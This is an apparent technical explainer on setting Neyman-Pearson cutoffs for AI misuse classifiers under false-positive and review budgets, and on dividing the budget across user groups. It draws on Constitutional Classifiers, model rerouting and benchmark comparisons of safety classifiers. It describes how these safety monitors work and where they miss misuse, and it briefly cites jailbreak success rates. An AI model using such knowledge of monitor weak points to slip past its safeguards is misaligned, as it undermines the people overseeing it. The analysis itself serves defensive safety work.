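# Neyman-Pearson cutoffs for misuse classifiers under a false-positive budget, with and without equal refusal rates across user groups

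## What a misuse classifier decides and what a false-positive budget limits

A misuse classifier is a model that scores how likely each request to an AI system, or each request together with its answer, is to be harmful. AI companies run these classifiers alongside their language models to stop misuse such as making chemical weapons or breaking into computer networks. The classifier flags anything that scores above a cutoff the company picks. No classifier separates harmful from harmless requests perfectly, so a cutoff low enough to catch most misuse also catches some harmless requests. Companies limit how much of this over-refusal they accept.

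Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved the problem of choosing a cutoff under such a limit in 1933, for tests that decide between two hypotheses. Their lemma identifies the rule that detects the most true cases at a given rate of false alarms. Research on fairness in machine learning adds the concern that false alarms may fall much more heavily on some groups of users than on others, and an operator may want to even them out.

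### From score to consequence

Suppose a user asks Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, how a particular toxin might be modified. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, classifiers check every request and everything else the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a flag.

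*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier Anthropic system that rescores the answer at every token (a word or piece of a word) as the model writes it, and stops the answer as soon as one score passes the cutoff. The answer's effective score is the highest it reaches at any point, so a longer answer has more chances to pass the cutoff.

If the toxin question scores above the cutoff, Fable 5 does not answer it. The system reruns the question on a weaker model in the same conversation, shows a notice and labels the answer with that model's name. Biology and chemistry questions go to Claude Opus 5, and questions about offensive hacking go to Claude Opus 4.8. If the user has turned rerouting off, the conversation pauses instead, and the user can edit the message or manually send it to a weaker model. Opus has its own safeguards, which may also block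 the rerun.

At the launch, Anthropic called an answer from Opus "a far better experience than an outright refusal". That is probably right for someone asking about a blood test. The claim is less convincing for a drug designer who came for the stronger model, and Anthropic's help page advises against using Fable 5 for professional biology research.

Rerouting can also happen without users knowing. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic had covertly limited the model's use for AI research, then withdrew the policy after researchers and developers objected. Hiding a restriction also deprives the operator of information, since users cannot report a mistaken flag they never see.

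The remaining possibility is human review, which can come well after the exchange. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it required that all traffic on the model be kept for 30 days, with every human access logged, to help find attacks spread over many requests and identify false positives. It has since relaxed that rule for eligible enterprise customers. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that these customers will store the data themselves and by default do any human review, and that they can use the model with zero data retention until that system is ready. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post on the earlier system, also raised the option of investigating users who repeatedly set off the classifiers.

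### Errors, rates and the ROC curve

A classifier makes a false positive when it flags a harmless request and a false negative when it lets a harmful one through. Write S for the score and c for the cutoff. Two rates then describe the classifier at that cutoff:

- false-positive rate: FPR(c) = P(S > c | harmless), the share of harmless requests that the classifier flags
- detection rate: TPR(c) = P(S > c | harmful), the share of harmful requests that it flags, which statisticians call the true-positive rate or power

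Lowering the cutoff never lowers the detection rate or the false-positive rate. Plotting the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the cutoff varies gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It runs from the corner where the classifier flags nothing to the corner where it flags everything, and an uninformative score gives the diagonal between them. Changing the cutoff only moves the operator along the curve, so getting more detection at the same false-positive rate requires a better classifier, which raises the curve.

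Fable 5's first months include examples of both. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explained that it deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are likely benign. It had made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, which is a move along the curve. In August, in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic announced a biology classifier retrained on rewritten rules, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. Anthropic said the new classifier still generally fired on harmful and dual-use research content, which suggests a lifted curve. But it gave no detection rate alongside the 85%, so outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction came from a better classifier and how much from leniency.

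Both rates also depend on who decides what is harmless. For hacking-related requests, Anthropic distinguishes prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk dual uses such as penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), low-risk dual uses such as scanning public networks, and benign uses such as debugging. It aims to block penetration testing on Fable 5 regardless of who asks. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the updated Fable 5.1, false positives are uses that the company does not intend the classifier to block, so blocking an honest penetration tester does not count as one, although the tester would say it should.

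Changing which uses are permitted therefore changes the reported numbers even if the classifier gets no better. Anthropic expected Fable 5.1's hacking safeguards to intervene about 60% less often per session in Claude Code, its programming tool, and attributed part of the drop to its decision to let the model search for software vulnerabilities.

### Why most flags can be wrong when the false-positive rate is tiny

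Neither rate reveals how many flags are right. That share is the precision, and it depends on prevalence, the share of all requests that are harmful. With π for prevalence,

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR).

A hypothetical service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful, and uses a classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.05% and a detection rate of 80%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
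|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | about 5,000 | about 9,994,000 | 9,999,000 |
| All | about 5,800 | about 9,994,200 | 10,000,000 |

Precision is 800 out of 5,800, or 14%. Roughly six in seven flags are against people who did nothing wrong, even though the classifier flags only one harmless request in 2,000. A flag is still strong evidence, because it multiplies the odds that a request is harmful by 0.80/0.0005 = 1,600. But harmful requests are so rare that this raises the odds only from 1:9,999 to about 1:6.

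Even if the classifier caught all 1,000 harmful requests, precision would rise only to 17%. Halving the false-positive rate while keeping detection at 80% would raise it to 24%. Prevalence affects precision even more, and the figure of 1 in 10,000 is only an assumption. At 1 in 1,000, the same classifier would have a precision of 62%.

Whether 14% is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. An operator can accept it if a flag only moves one question to a somewhat weaker model, but it would be indefensible if each flag closed an account.

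### The rates Anthropic has reached

An operator's false-positive budget, written α, is the highest false-positive rate it will accept. The first prototype that Sharma and colleagues tested had in effect no budget. They put robustness first, and the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

For the next version they set limits. They tried combinations of cutoffs for two classifiers, one reading the user's input and one reading the model's output, and kept the combination that detected the most jailbreaks (prompts built to get round safeguards) within three caps on false positives:

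- an increase of at most 0.5% over the unguarded model on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations
- a rate of at most 5% on single-turn WildChat queries
- an increase of at most 5% on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse

This is the Neyman-Pearson problem with three budgets instead of one. The resulting system, which guarded against chemical-weapons requests, cut the success rate of test jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals on Claude.ai rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. Anthropic noted that this increase was not statistically significant.

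*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) reported a refusal rate of 0.05% for the successor system, measured over a month of shadow deployment, in which a system scores live traffic without acting on it. Hired attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 1,700 hours of attempts to break the system.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, but the two numbers measure different things. The older number is the increase in refusals over an unguarded model, counted in conversations, and the newer one is the share of all queries refused, including those rightly refused. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the older two-classifier design on production traffic, it refused 0.073%, so most of the apparent improvement was present before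 they changed the design. The new design's clear gains were in efficiency and robustness. It used 3.5% as much computing power as that older design, and attackers found serious vulnerabilities about a quarter as often per attempt.

### How two stages share one budget

The system saves computation by using a cascade. A linear probe screens every exchange by computing a weighted sum of activations, the internal numbers that the main model already produces as it writes, so the probe adds almost no computation. When the probe's score passes a cutoff, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier, a fine-tuned small language model, and combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier. It refuses only if the combined score is high. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes a similar arrangement in Claude Opus 5.

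A harmless request has to fail both checks before its sender notices anything, so the rates multiply:

overall FPR = (share of harmless requests escalated) × (share of those then refused).

The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the full system refused 0.05%, or roughly 0.9% of the escalated requests. On 10 million requests a day, 550,000 would go to the more compute-intensive check, and 545,000 of them would pass with no visible effect. The probe can therefore wrongly flag requests a hundred times as often as the full system can wrongly refuse them.

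Detection rates multiply in the same way. If the probe escalates 95% of harmful requests and the combined score catches 84% of those, overall detection is 80%. Later stages cannot recover the 5% that the probe misses. An operator therefore wants a low cutoff on the probe, limited mainly by the cost of computing, and uses the false-positive budget to set the final cutoff. Cunningham and colleagues took this approach in an earlier cascade without a probe, setting the screening cutoff to flag the vast majority of known attacks and the final cutoff to flag 0.1% of WildChat.

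In the 2025 design, by contrast, either the input classifier or the output classifier could block an exchange alone. Their false positives therefore added up, apart from any overlap, and each classifier had to produce few enough to keep the combined total within the budget.

### Refusal budgets and review budgets

A refusal budget caps the share of harmless requests that the classifier flags: FPR ≤ α. A review budget caps the share of all requests that it flags, correctly or not: π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR ≤ ρ, where ρ might be the share of traffic that a team of reviewers can read. The two limits are nearly the same when misuse is rare (π is small), but they differ more as misuse becomes more common, because correct flags also count toward the review budget.

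Suppose reviewers in the worked example can handle 5,800 flags a day, and harmful requests rise tenfold to 10,000. The classifier then raises about 13,000 flags, of which 8,000 are correct. Its false-positive rate has not changed, so the operator can keep the same cutoff under a refusal budget. Under a review budget, the operator must either hire more reviewers or raise the cutoff, which would miss a larger share of the misuse. A group's misuse also counts against a review budget, even if the classifier treats that group's harmless requests exactly like everyone else's.

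Published figures often combine false positives with correct blocks. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. As The Hacker News (2026) pointed out, that number includes correct blocks, so it puts an upper limit on total disruption but doesn't measure the false-positive rate. It also counts sessions rather than requests, and a session can hold many requests. At a false-positive rate of 0.05% per request, a session of 100 harmless requests would have a 4.9% chance of at least one flag if the errors were independent. In practice the errors cluster, because the requests in a session tend to concern the same subject.

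When false positives cluster by subject, they also cluster among the people who ask about that subject. Fewer than 5% of Fable 5's sessions involved a fallback, but Anthropic was intentionally blocking almost all biology queries, so a biology teacher could expect a flag on nearly every biology question. False positives can be just as unevenly spread under a far smaller budget. If chemists send 2% of harmless requests and the classifier flags 1.5% of theirs and 0.02% of everyone else's, the overall rate is only about 0.05%, but a chemist's harmless request is 75 times as likely to be refused. These numbers are invented, but Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers raised false positives more noticeably on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic.

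Anthropic has begun to offer looser safeguards to some verified professionals. A more general remedy is to require the same false-positive rate in every user group, whether the groups are defined by profession, language or something else. The fairness literature calls this equal-refusal constraint predictive equality. One cutoff for everyone will usually violate it. We then need to know how far each group's cutoff has to move, and how much misuse goes undetected as a result if the overall budget α stays the same.

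## The Neyman-Pearson cutoff for a single population

We first treat all users as one population and ask which requests a company should flag if it can flag at most a share α of the harmless ones. Let p₁(x) be the probability of request x among harmful requests and p₀(x) its probability among harmless ones. The likelihood ratio, L(x) = p₁(x)/p₀(x), is how many times as common the request is among harmful requests as among harmless ones.

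By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, no rule with a false-positive rate of at most α detects more misuse than the rule that flags every request with L(x) > k and no request with L(x) < k, where k makes that rule's false-positive rate exactly α.

In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Neyman and Pearson described such a test as a "rule of behaviour". Someone who follows it will rarely be wrong in the long run, but learns nothing certain about any single case. A misuse flag has the same limitation, since most flags can be wrong even under the best available rule.

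The hypothetical service in the previous section had a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, a false-positive rate of 0.05% and a detection rate of 80%. Suppose its requests come in five types:

| Type | Share of harmful requests | Share of harmless requests | Likelihood ratio | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.01% | 5,000 | 33% |
| B | 24% | 0.02% | 1,200 | 11% |
| C | 12% | 0.04% | 300 | 2.9% |
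| D | 10% | 1% | 10 | 0.1% |
| E | 4% | 98.93% | 0.04 | 0.0004% |

With α = 0.05%, the operator starts at the top and flags all of A and B. This uses 0.03% and leaves 0.02%, enough to flag half of C. Detection is 50 + 24 + 6 = 80%.

### Why no other rule detects more

Suppose the operator stops flagging half of type B and uses the freed 0.01% to flag type D instead. It loses 12 percentage points of detection on type B and gains 0.1 on type D. Moving budget from a high-ratio request to a low-ratio one always reduces detection, and Neyman and Pearson's proof generalises this argument.

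Let X be the set of requests that only the likelihood-ratio rule flags, and Y the set that only a rival rule flags. If both rules use the full budget, they flag equal shares of harmless requests, so X and Y each contain the same share δ of all harmless requests. Every request in X has a likelihood ratio of at least k, so X contains at least k·δ of the harmful requests. Every request in Y has a ratio of at most k, so Y contains at most k·δ. The rival therefore detects no more harmful requests than the likelihood-ratio rule. This also holds if the rival leaves some of the budget unused, because Y then contains a smaller share of the harmless requests than X.

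The constant k is also the slope of the ROC curve at the operating point, which is the rate at which detection rises with the false-positive budget α. At k = 300, raising α from 0.05% to 0.06% increases detection by 300 × 0.01 = 3 percentage points. The curve flattens as the budget grows. The first 0.01% of budget adds 50 points of detection, while flagging all of type D would take a further 1% and add only 10.

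### Harmless requests alone set the constant

The cutoff k satisfies P(L > k | harmless) = α, so it is the 1−α quantile of the ratio among harmless requests. For α = 0.05%, that is the 99.95th percentile. Given the ratios, k doesn't depend on the prevalence of misuse or the number of harmful requests. Harmful requests do affect the ratios themselves, and so the order in which requests are flagged. Once a classifier has fixed that order, an operator can estimate the cutoff from a calibration set of harmless requests alone, which is convenient because harmless traffic is plentiful and confirmed misuse is scarce.

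The classifier can output any score that rises whenever the ratio rises. Such a score ranks requests in the same order as the ratio, so a cutoff at its 99.95th percentile among harmless requests flags the same requests.

Ties complicate this, because all type C requests have the same ratio and flagging all of them would exceed the budget. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) uses a general version of the lemma that allows a random choice for requests exactly at the cutoff. Here the operator would flag each type C request with probability one half. Without randomizing, it could reach only 74% detection and would leave two fifths of its budget unused.

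Random refusals are awkward in a real service because two people who send the same harmless question may get different treatment, and a misuser who gets through half the time can try again. A finer score is usually better because it separates tied requests using real differences between them.

Coarse scores can reduce the share of unsafe items a classifier catches at a given false-positive rate. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, compared two safety scores from QwQ-32B, an open language model. One was the probability the model assigned to the verdict "unsafe", and the other was the model's stated confidence, a number from 0 to 100. Without written reasoning, the probability caught an average of 30.6% of unsafe items at a 1% false-positive rate, while the stated confidence caught 10.0%, and none on several test sets. Yet the two scores ranked items similarly, with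 an average rank correlation above 0.8. Chegini and colleagues attribute the difference to the coarseness of the stated numbers, which leaves no cutoff with a false-positive rate close to the desired one.

### The same rule as a probability or a price

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a request is harmful are L(x)·π/(1−π), where π is prevalence. The odds rise with the ratio, so a cutoff k on the ratio is also a cutoff t on the probability of harm:

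t = πk / (πk + 1 − π).

For the hypothetical service, k = 300 corresponds to t = 2.9%.

*Imbalanced classification* (Feng, Zhou and Tong, 2020) compares this rule with two others that also use a cutoff on the probability. The first minimises the total number of errors by flagging any request that is more likely harmful than not. Here it would flag nothing, because even a type A request is probably harmless. The second minimises expected cost by flagging a request when its probability of being harmful exceeds C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN), where C_FP is the cost of a false positive and C_FN is the cost of a missed harm.

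Every false-positive budget therefore implies a ratio of costs. Setting the two cutoffs equal gives

C_FN/C_FP = (1 − π)/(πk),

which is 9,999/300, or about 33, for the hypothetical service. A budget of 0.05% is the same policy as declaring one missed harmful request to be as bad as 33 wrongful refusals.

An operator can also set the cutoff by comparing how bad the two kinds of error are. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies this approach to releasing a model after safety tests. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the model is initially as likely to be unsafe as not, release is justified only if the test results are at least 100 times as probable for a safe model as for an unsafe one. The same 100-to-1 weighting gives a very different cutoff for misuse because misuse is so rare. If 1 in 10,000 requests is misuse,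 and missing one is 100 times as bad as flagging a legitimate request, the operator should flag requests whose likelihood ratio exceeds about 100. The hypothetical service would then flag all of type C, detecting 86% of misuse with a false-positive rate of 0.07%.

A fixed false-positive budget and a fixed trade-off between missed harms and refusals give different cutoffs when prevalence changes. Suppose misuse becomes ten times as common. With a fixed budget, k stays at 300, which now implies that one missed harm is as bad as 3.3 refusals, down from 33. An operator that still considered a missed harm as bad as 33 refusals would lower k to 30, flag all of type C and accept more over-refusal. A fixed budget protects harmless users when other people's misuse surges, but it lets more of that misuse through.

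### Why operators set budgets instead of costs

Neyman and Pearson left the balance between the two errors to whoever uses the test. They recalled Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes should be needed to convict a prisoner. The answer depends on the punishment, the danger from released criminals and current ethical views, none of which can be derived from mathematics.

The same difficulty arises in medicine. Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, points out that errors in disease screening cause harms such as anxiety and pain that are hard to quantify exactly, so clinicians fix the accuracy for one class of patient and do as well as they can on the other. Feng and colleagues add that assigning costs to errors is sometimes "difficult or immoral". Statisticians had long used the lemma to justify hypothesis tests, but its use in classification began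 only in this century, according to *Non-splitting Neyman-Pearson Classifiers* (2021).

A company has a practical reason to set a false-positive budget for a misuse classifier. It can measure its refusals, compare them with complaints and publish the rate, but it cannot observe how much harm results from missing one request about nerve agents. Most such requests lead nowhere, and a few might contribute to a catastrophe.

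The operator should still work out how many false refusals its budget implies it would accept to catch one more harmful request. Accepting thirty-three may be reasonable to catch a request for a phishing email. For a request that seeks serious help with a chemical weapon, that number looks far too low, unless other safeguards are likely to stop the attempt.

The limit can also apply to missed detections instead of false positives. Huang's simulations fix the detection rate for disease at 95% and then minimize false alarms. A company most concerned about missing misuse could do the same, and the best rule would still be a cutoff on the likelihood ratio. But the company would have to set that cutoff using harmful requests, which are few and change as attackers adapt.

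### Why a review budget also gives a cutoff on the probability of harm

The general lemma that Zeng and colleagues use covers any goal and any limit that are sums over requests. With a single limit, the operator should flag the requests that contribute most to the goal per unit of budget. Under a refusal budget, request x adds p₁(x) to detection and uses p₀(x) of the budget, so its contribution per unit is p₁(x)/p₀(x) = L(x).

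Both correct and false flags count against a review budget ρ. Flagging request x adds π·p₁(x) to the misuse caught and uses π·p₁(x) + (1−π)·p₀(x) of the budget. The first quantity divided by the second is the probability that x is harmful. Each flagged request takes one place in the reviewers' queue, so the places should go to the requests most likely to be harmful.

The ranking of requests is therefore the same under both budgets, and only the cutoff differs. A refusal budget sets the cutoff at a quantile of the scores of harmless requests. A review budget sets it at the 1−ρ quantile of the scores of all requests, so that cutoff changes with the prevalence of misuse.

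With the earlier example's 5,800 reviews a day, the operator can at first flag A, B and half of C, just as under the refusal budget. After a tenfold rise in misuse, there are about 6,000 requests a day of type A alone, more than the reviewers can handle, and detection falls from 80% to 48%.

### Severity

The lemma counts harmful requests and gives each the same weight. A request for a crude insult and a request for a pathogen's enhancement each add one to the total. An operator that cares about the difference can give each request a severity v(x), the expected damage if it is harmful and gets through. The goal becomes to catch as much severity as possible within the same false-positive budget, and the best rule is to flag when

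v(x)·L(x) > k′,

where k′ is the 1−α quantile of v(x)·L(x) among harmless requests. In terms of probability, the operator multiplies the odds of harm by the severity and flags whatever comes out highest.

If a harmful type D request is 50 times as severe as a harmful request of any of the other four types, D's weighted ratio is 500, which puts it above C but below B. The last 0.02% of the budget then goes to D, which is enough to flag one type D request in 50. Overall detection drops from 80% to 74.2%, because the classifier loses 6 points from C and gains 0.2 from D. The severity caught still rises, because the 0.2 points from D count as 10 when weighted by severity, more than the 6 lost from C. If type D requests were more than 500 times as severe as the others, D would take the entire budget. The classifier would then flag one type D request in 20 and nothing else, and would detect 0.5%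 of misuse.

So severity weights can change which policy is best, but they bring back some of the judgements that the budget was meant to avoid, because the operator has to compare harms with one another. It still doesn't have to compare them with refusals. Companies with a separate budget for each kind of misuse compare harms anyway. Suppose the same small increase in the budget would catch either ten more hacking requests a day or one more biology request. If the company is content with its current split, it is treating a biology request as ten times as severe as a hacking request.

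The lemma also treats all false positives alike, regardless of which users they affect. Neyman and Pearson wrote that when a false alarm is unavoidable, "it does not matter on which sample we make it". In a footnote, they allowed that other values may matter if the accepted samples will be used and the rejected ones thrown away. A user whose request is refused is in a position close to that of a rejected sample.

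### When the score puts requests in the wrong order

All of this assumes that the operator knows p₁ and p₀, but a real classifier's score only approximates their ratio. The operator can still meet the budget with any score by setting the cutoff at the 99.95th percentile of scores on harmless requests, which flags 0.05% of them. Even a random score would meet the budget this way while detecting only 0.05% of misuse, so an operator that monitors only its false-positive rate will not notice if the classifier ranks requests badly.

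Measures of overall ranking may not reveal it either. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. This area also equals the average detection rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%. For the five types in their correct order, it is 0.9791.

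If a classifier reverses the top three and ranks them C, B, A, the 0.05% budget covers all of C and half of B, and detection falls from 80% to 24%. The area under the ROC curve falls only to 0.9787. The budget spans one two-thousandth of the horizontal axis, so two classifiers whose curves differ only within that range can differ in area by at most 0.0005.

Huang therefore warns that a classifier tuned for the largest area can be a poor choice at the point where it will operate. Chegini and colleagues found this problem in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model they had trained to detect unsafe text. Having the model reason in writing before its verdict improved its overall accuracy, but at a 1% false-positive rate it caught 13.8% of unsafe items with reasoning and 40.0% without.

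The reasoning had pushed the scores towards the extremes. In one example, an untrained version of the model initially gave a safe message a 9% probability of being unsafe, then raised it to 99% as it reasoned towards the wrong answer. Confident mistakes like this fill the top of the ranking, and a strict cutoff flags only the messages there.

### Near-equal F1 scores, unequal detection

A comparison from November 2026 shows the same problem in newer models. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, introduced an open classifier from the AI company Reflection that scores requests and answers in 14 categories of harm. They compared it with seven other open models using F1, a common measure that combines precision and detection at a single cutoff:

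F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate).

F1 is high only if both are high. Each model used its default verdict or cutoff. Ovalle and colleagues then gave every model the same limit, choosing the lowest cutoff that flagged at most 5% of safe requests, and repeated this at 10%. The results for five of the models on requests were:

| Model | F1 | Safe requests flagged by default | Harmful requests caught at 5% limit | Harmful requests caught at 10% limit |
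|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 88.8% | 11.6% | 78.6% | 88.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5% | 8.6% | 46.6% | 87.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7% | 11.1% | 51.2% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.1% | 7.7% | 66.1% | 84.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 76.5% | 4.8% | 66.1% | 74.9% |

Iris and DeepSeek have almost the same F1 score and catch almost the same share of harmful requests at the 10% false-positive limit, but at the 5% limit Iris catches 78.6% and DeepSeek 46.6%. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B scores 12 points below DeepSeek on F1, but its catch rate at the 5% limit is almost 20 points higher.

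Ovalle and colleagues attribute the drop to verdict probabilities that cluster near 0 or 1. DeepSeek's default verdict flags 8.6% of safe requests. Meeting the 5% limit therefore means no longer flagging some requests that the model is nearly certain are unsafe, and its score hardly separates the right verdicts from the wrong ones.

Acting on a random subset of DeepSeek's default flags would have done slightly better than the score cutoff. Judging by its F1, the default verdict catches about 87% of harmful requests. Acting on a random 58% of its flags would lower the false-positive rate to 5% and still catch about 51%. By the lemma, a score that ranked requests by likelihood ratio could never do worse than this random selection. Part of the shortfall may come from ties, since Ovalle and colleagues kept requests with equal scores together, which can leave some of the 5% unused.

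At a lower reasoning effort setting, detection rose to 55.1% for DeepSeek and 70.6% for Qwen but fell to 41.2% for GLM.

Reflection built both Iris and the test, which favours Iris to an unknown degree. Setting the cutoffs on one part of the data and testing on another changed no model's result at the 5% limit by more than 1.2 points, so the choice of cutoffs is a smaller concern. The 5% limit is very loose, at 100 times the 0.05% refusal rate Anthropic reported for its newer system, although the test deliberately includes more borderline safe requests than ordinary traffic would. With only 1,716 safe requests, a 0.05% budget would allow no false positives, so the test cannot rank the models at that rate.

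The overall figures also weight every harm equally. At the 5% limit, Iris caught 88.3% of requests related to grooming and coercive control but only 61.1% of those about chemical weapons, its lowest rate in any category. GLM caught 65.6% of the chemical-weapons requests, only seven more than Iris out of 157. A company that gave chemical weapons enough weight would still prefer GLM, even though GLM caught far less misuse overall.

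## The best cutoffs when groups differ and equality is not required

Besides a request's score, an operator often knows something about the sender, such as the language they write in or a profession the company has verified. The operator can ignore this information and use a shared cutoff, which applies to everyone's raw score. Or it can use group-specific cutoffs, but then it must divide the false-positive budget among the groups. We first look for the division that detects the most misuse, without requiring equal refusal rates.

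### Dividing the budget

For each user group g, write:

- b_g for the group's share of all harmless requests
- h_g for its share of all harmful requests
- f_g for its false-positive rate
- R_g for its ROC curve, so that R_g(f_g) is its detection rate

The operator wants to

maximise Σ h_g R_g(f_g) subject to Σ b_g f_g = α.

Suppose it takes a small amount δ of the overall budget from group B and gives it to group A. B's false-positive rate falls by δ/b_B and A's rises by δ/b_A, so overall detection changes by

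δ × [h_A R_A′(f_A)/b_A − h_B R_B′(f_B)/b_B].

If the bracket is positive, the transfer catches more misuse. If it is negative, the opposite transfer does. At the best division neither helps, so the two terms are equal. The same holds for any number of groups:

h_g R_g′(f_g) = μ b_g for every group g.

The constant μ takes the value that uses up the budget. Like k in the single-population case, it is the rate at which overall detection rises with α. A group whose curve is never steep enough to satisfy the equation gets none of the budget.

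As with a single population, the slope R_g′ is the likelihood ratio for a request exactly at the cutoff. A small change in group g's cutoff c changes the group's true-positive and false-positive rates in proportion to p₁g(c) and p₀g(c), the densities of its harmful and harmless scores at c, so the slope is L_g(c) = p₁g(c)/p₀g(c).

Equal slopes guarantee the best division only if every group's ROC curve is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper as the false-positive rate rises. Gneiting and Vogel (2018), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves*, prove that a curve is concave exactly when the likelihood ratio never falls as the score rises. Curves estimated from real data usually are not concave everywhere, but an operator can fix this by merging neighbouring scores whose likelihood ratios are in the wrong order.

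### One cutoff on the probability of harm

The equation has a simpler reading. Let π_g be the prevalence of misuse in group g. The ratio h_g/b_g compares the group's odds of misuse with the odds in the whole population:

π_g/(1 − π_g) = (h_g/b_g) × π/(1 − π).

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a request is harmful, given its score s and its sender's group g, are L_g(s) × π_g/(1 − π_g). The best rule flags a request when h_g L_g(s)/b_g exceeds μ, which is equivalent to flagging it when those odds exceed μπ/(1 − π). Because this threshold is the same for every group, the operator can apply the best rule by using a single cutoff on the probability of harm given the score and the group.

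An operator that assigns penalties to errors instead of setting a false-positive budget also gets a single cutoff on the probability of harm for all groups, provided that the penalties are the same in every group.

The same probability of harm usually corresponds to a different raw-score cutoff in each group, unless the score is calibrated within each group. With such a score, 20% of the requests scored 0.2 are harmful in every group. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) proves that the best cutoff is then the same for all groups and depends only on how heavily each type of error is weighted. Calibration over all users together is not enough, because a score can be too high for one group and too low for another and still be right on average.

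Medlock and Oppenheim (2020), in *Optimal ROC Curves from Score Variable Threshold Tests*, show that if a score's ROC curve is concave, no other use of the score does better than a simple cutoff. But an operator cannot use this check to find out whether it detects less misuse by ignoring groups, because a shared cutoff may be the best rule based on the score alone and still be worse than a rule that also uses the group.

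Whether a classifier needs a group label depends on whether the request's text already shows the group. A request's language is visible in its text, so an ideal classifier would already account for it, though real classifiers often don't. A verified profession usually isn't in the text, so even an ideal text classifier would need the label.

Cai and Sun, in *Simultaneous Testing of Grouped Hypotheses*, give an extreme case with two groups, where the harmless cases in one look exactly like the harmful cases in the other, so nobody could classify a case without knowing its group. They study thousands of simultaneous statistical tests and limit the share of flags that are false instead of the false-positive rate. In their simulations, a single cutoff on the probability that a case is harmful, calculated using its group, beat both pooling everyone and testing each group separately under the same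 limit. Separate testing does not make full use of the group information, because the same limit in every group does not necessarily give the most detections overall.

### A worked example with two groups

Suppose a classifier's scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. Scores for harmless requests average 0 in group A and 0.5 in group B, and scores for harmful requests average 3 in both. Group A sends 90% of the harmless requests and 90% of the harmful ones, so prevalence is the same in the two groups. The false-positive budget α is 1%.

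Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. A shared cutoff c has to satisfy

0.9 × [1 − Φ(c)] + 0.1 × [1 − Φ(c − 0.5)] = 0.01,

which gives c = 2.409. It refuses 0.80% of A's harmless requests and 2.81% of B's. It detects 1 − Φ(2.409 − 3) = 72.3% of the misuse in each group.

To see whether another division would do better, we need the two likelihood ratios. For normal scores they are

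L_A(s) = exp(3s − 4.5) and L_B(s) = exp(2.5s − 4.375).

At the shared cutoff, L_A is 15.3 and L_B is 5.2. A small amount of budget therefore catches about three times as much misuse in group A as in group B, and the operator should move some of it to A by lowering A's cutoff and raising B's. Because h_g = b_g here, it should stop when both ratios equal μ:

c_A = (ln μ + 4.5)/3 and c_B = (ln μ + 4.375)/2.5.

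Putting these into the budget equation gives μ = 12.3, c_A = 2.335 and c_B = 2.752.

| | Cutoff for A | Cutoff for B | A's false-positive rate | B's false-positive rate | Detection in A | Detection in B | Overall detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cutoff | 2.409 | 2.409 | 0.80% | 2.81% | 72.3% | 72.3% | 72.3% |
| Best cutoffs | 2.335 | 2.752 | 0.98% | 1.21% | 74.7% | 59.8% | 73.2% |

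If prevalence is 1 in 10,000, a request whose score is at either of the best cutoffs has a 0.12% chance of being harmful. At the shared cutoff, the chance is 0.15% for a request from group A and 0.05% for one from group B.

Overall detection rises by less than a percentage point, because B is small. If B sent half of the harmless requests and half of the harmful ones, the gain would be 2.2 points. The effect on B's users is much larger. Out of 10,000 harmless requests, 1,000 of them from B, the shared cutoff refuses 72 from A and 28 from B, while the best cutoffs refuse 88 from A and 12 from B. B's refusal rate falls by more than half, even though equal refusal rates were not required. However, the operator now misses 40% of the misuse in group B, up from 28%.

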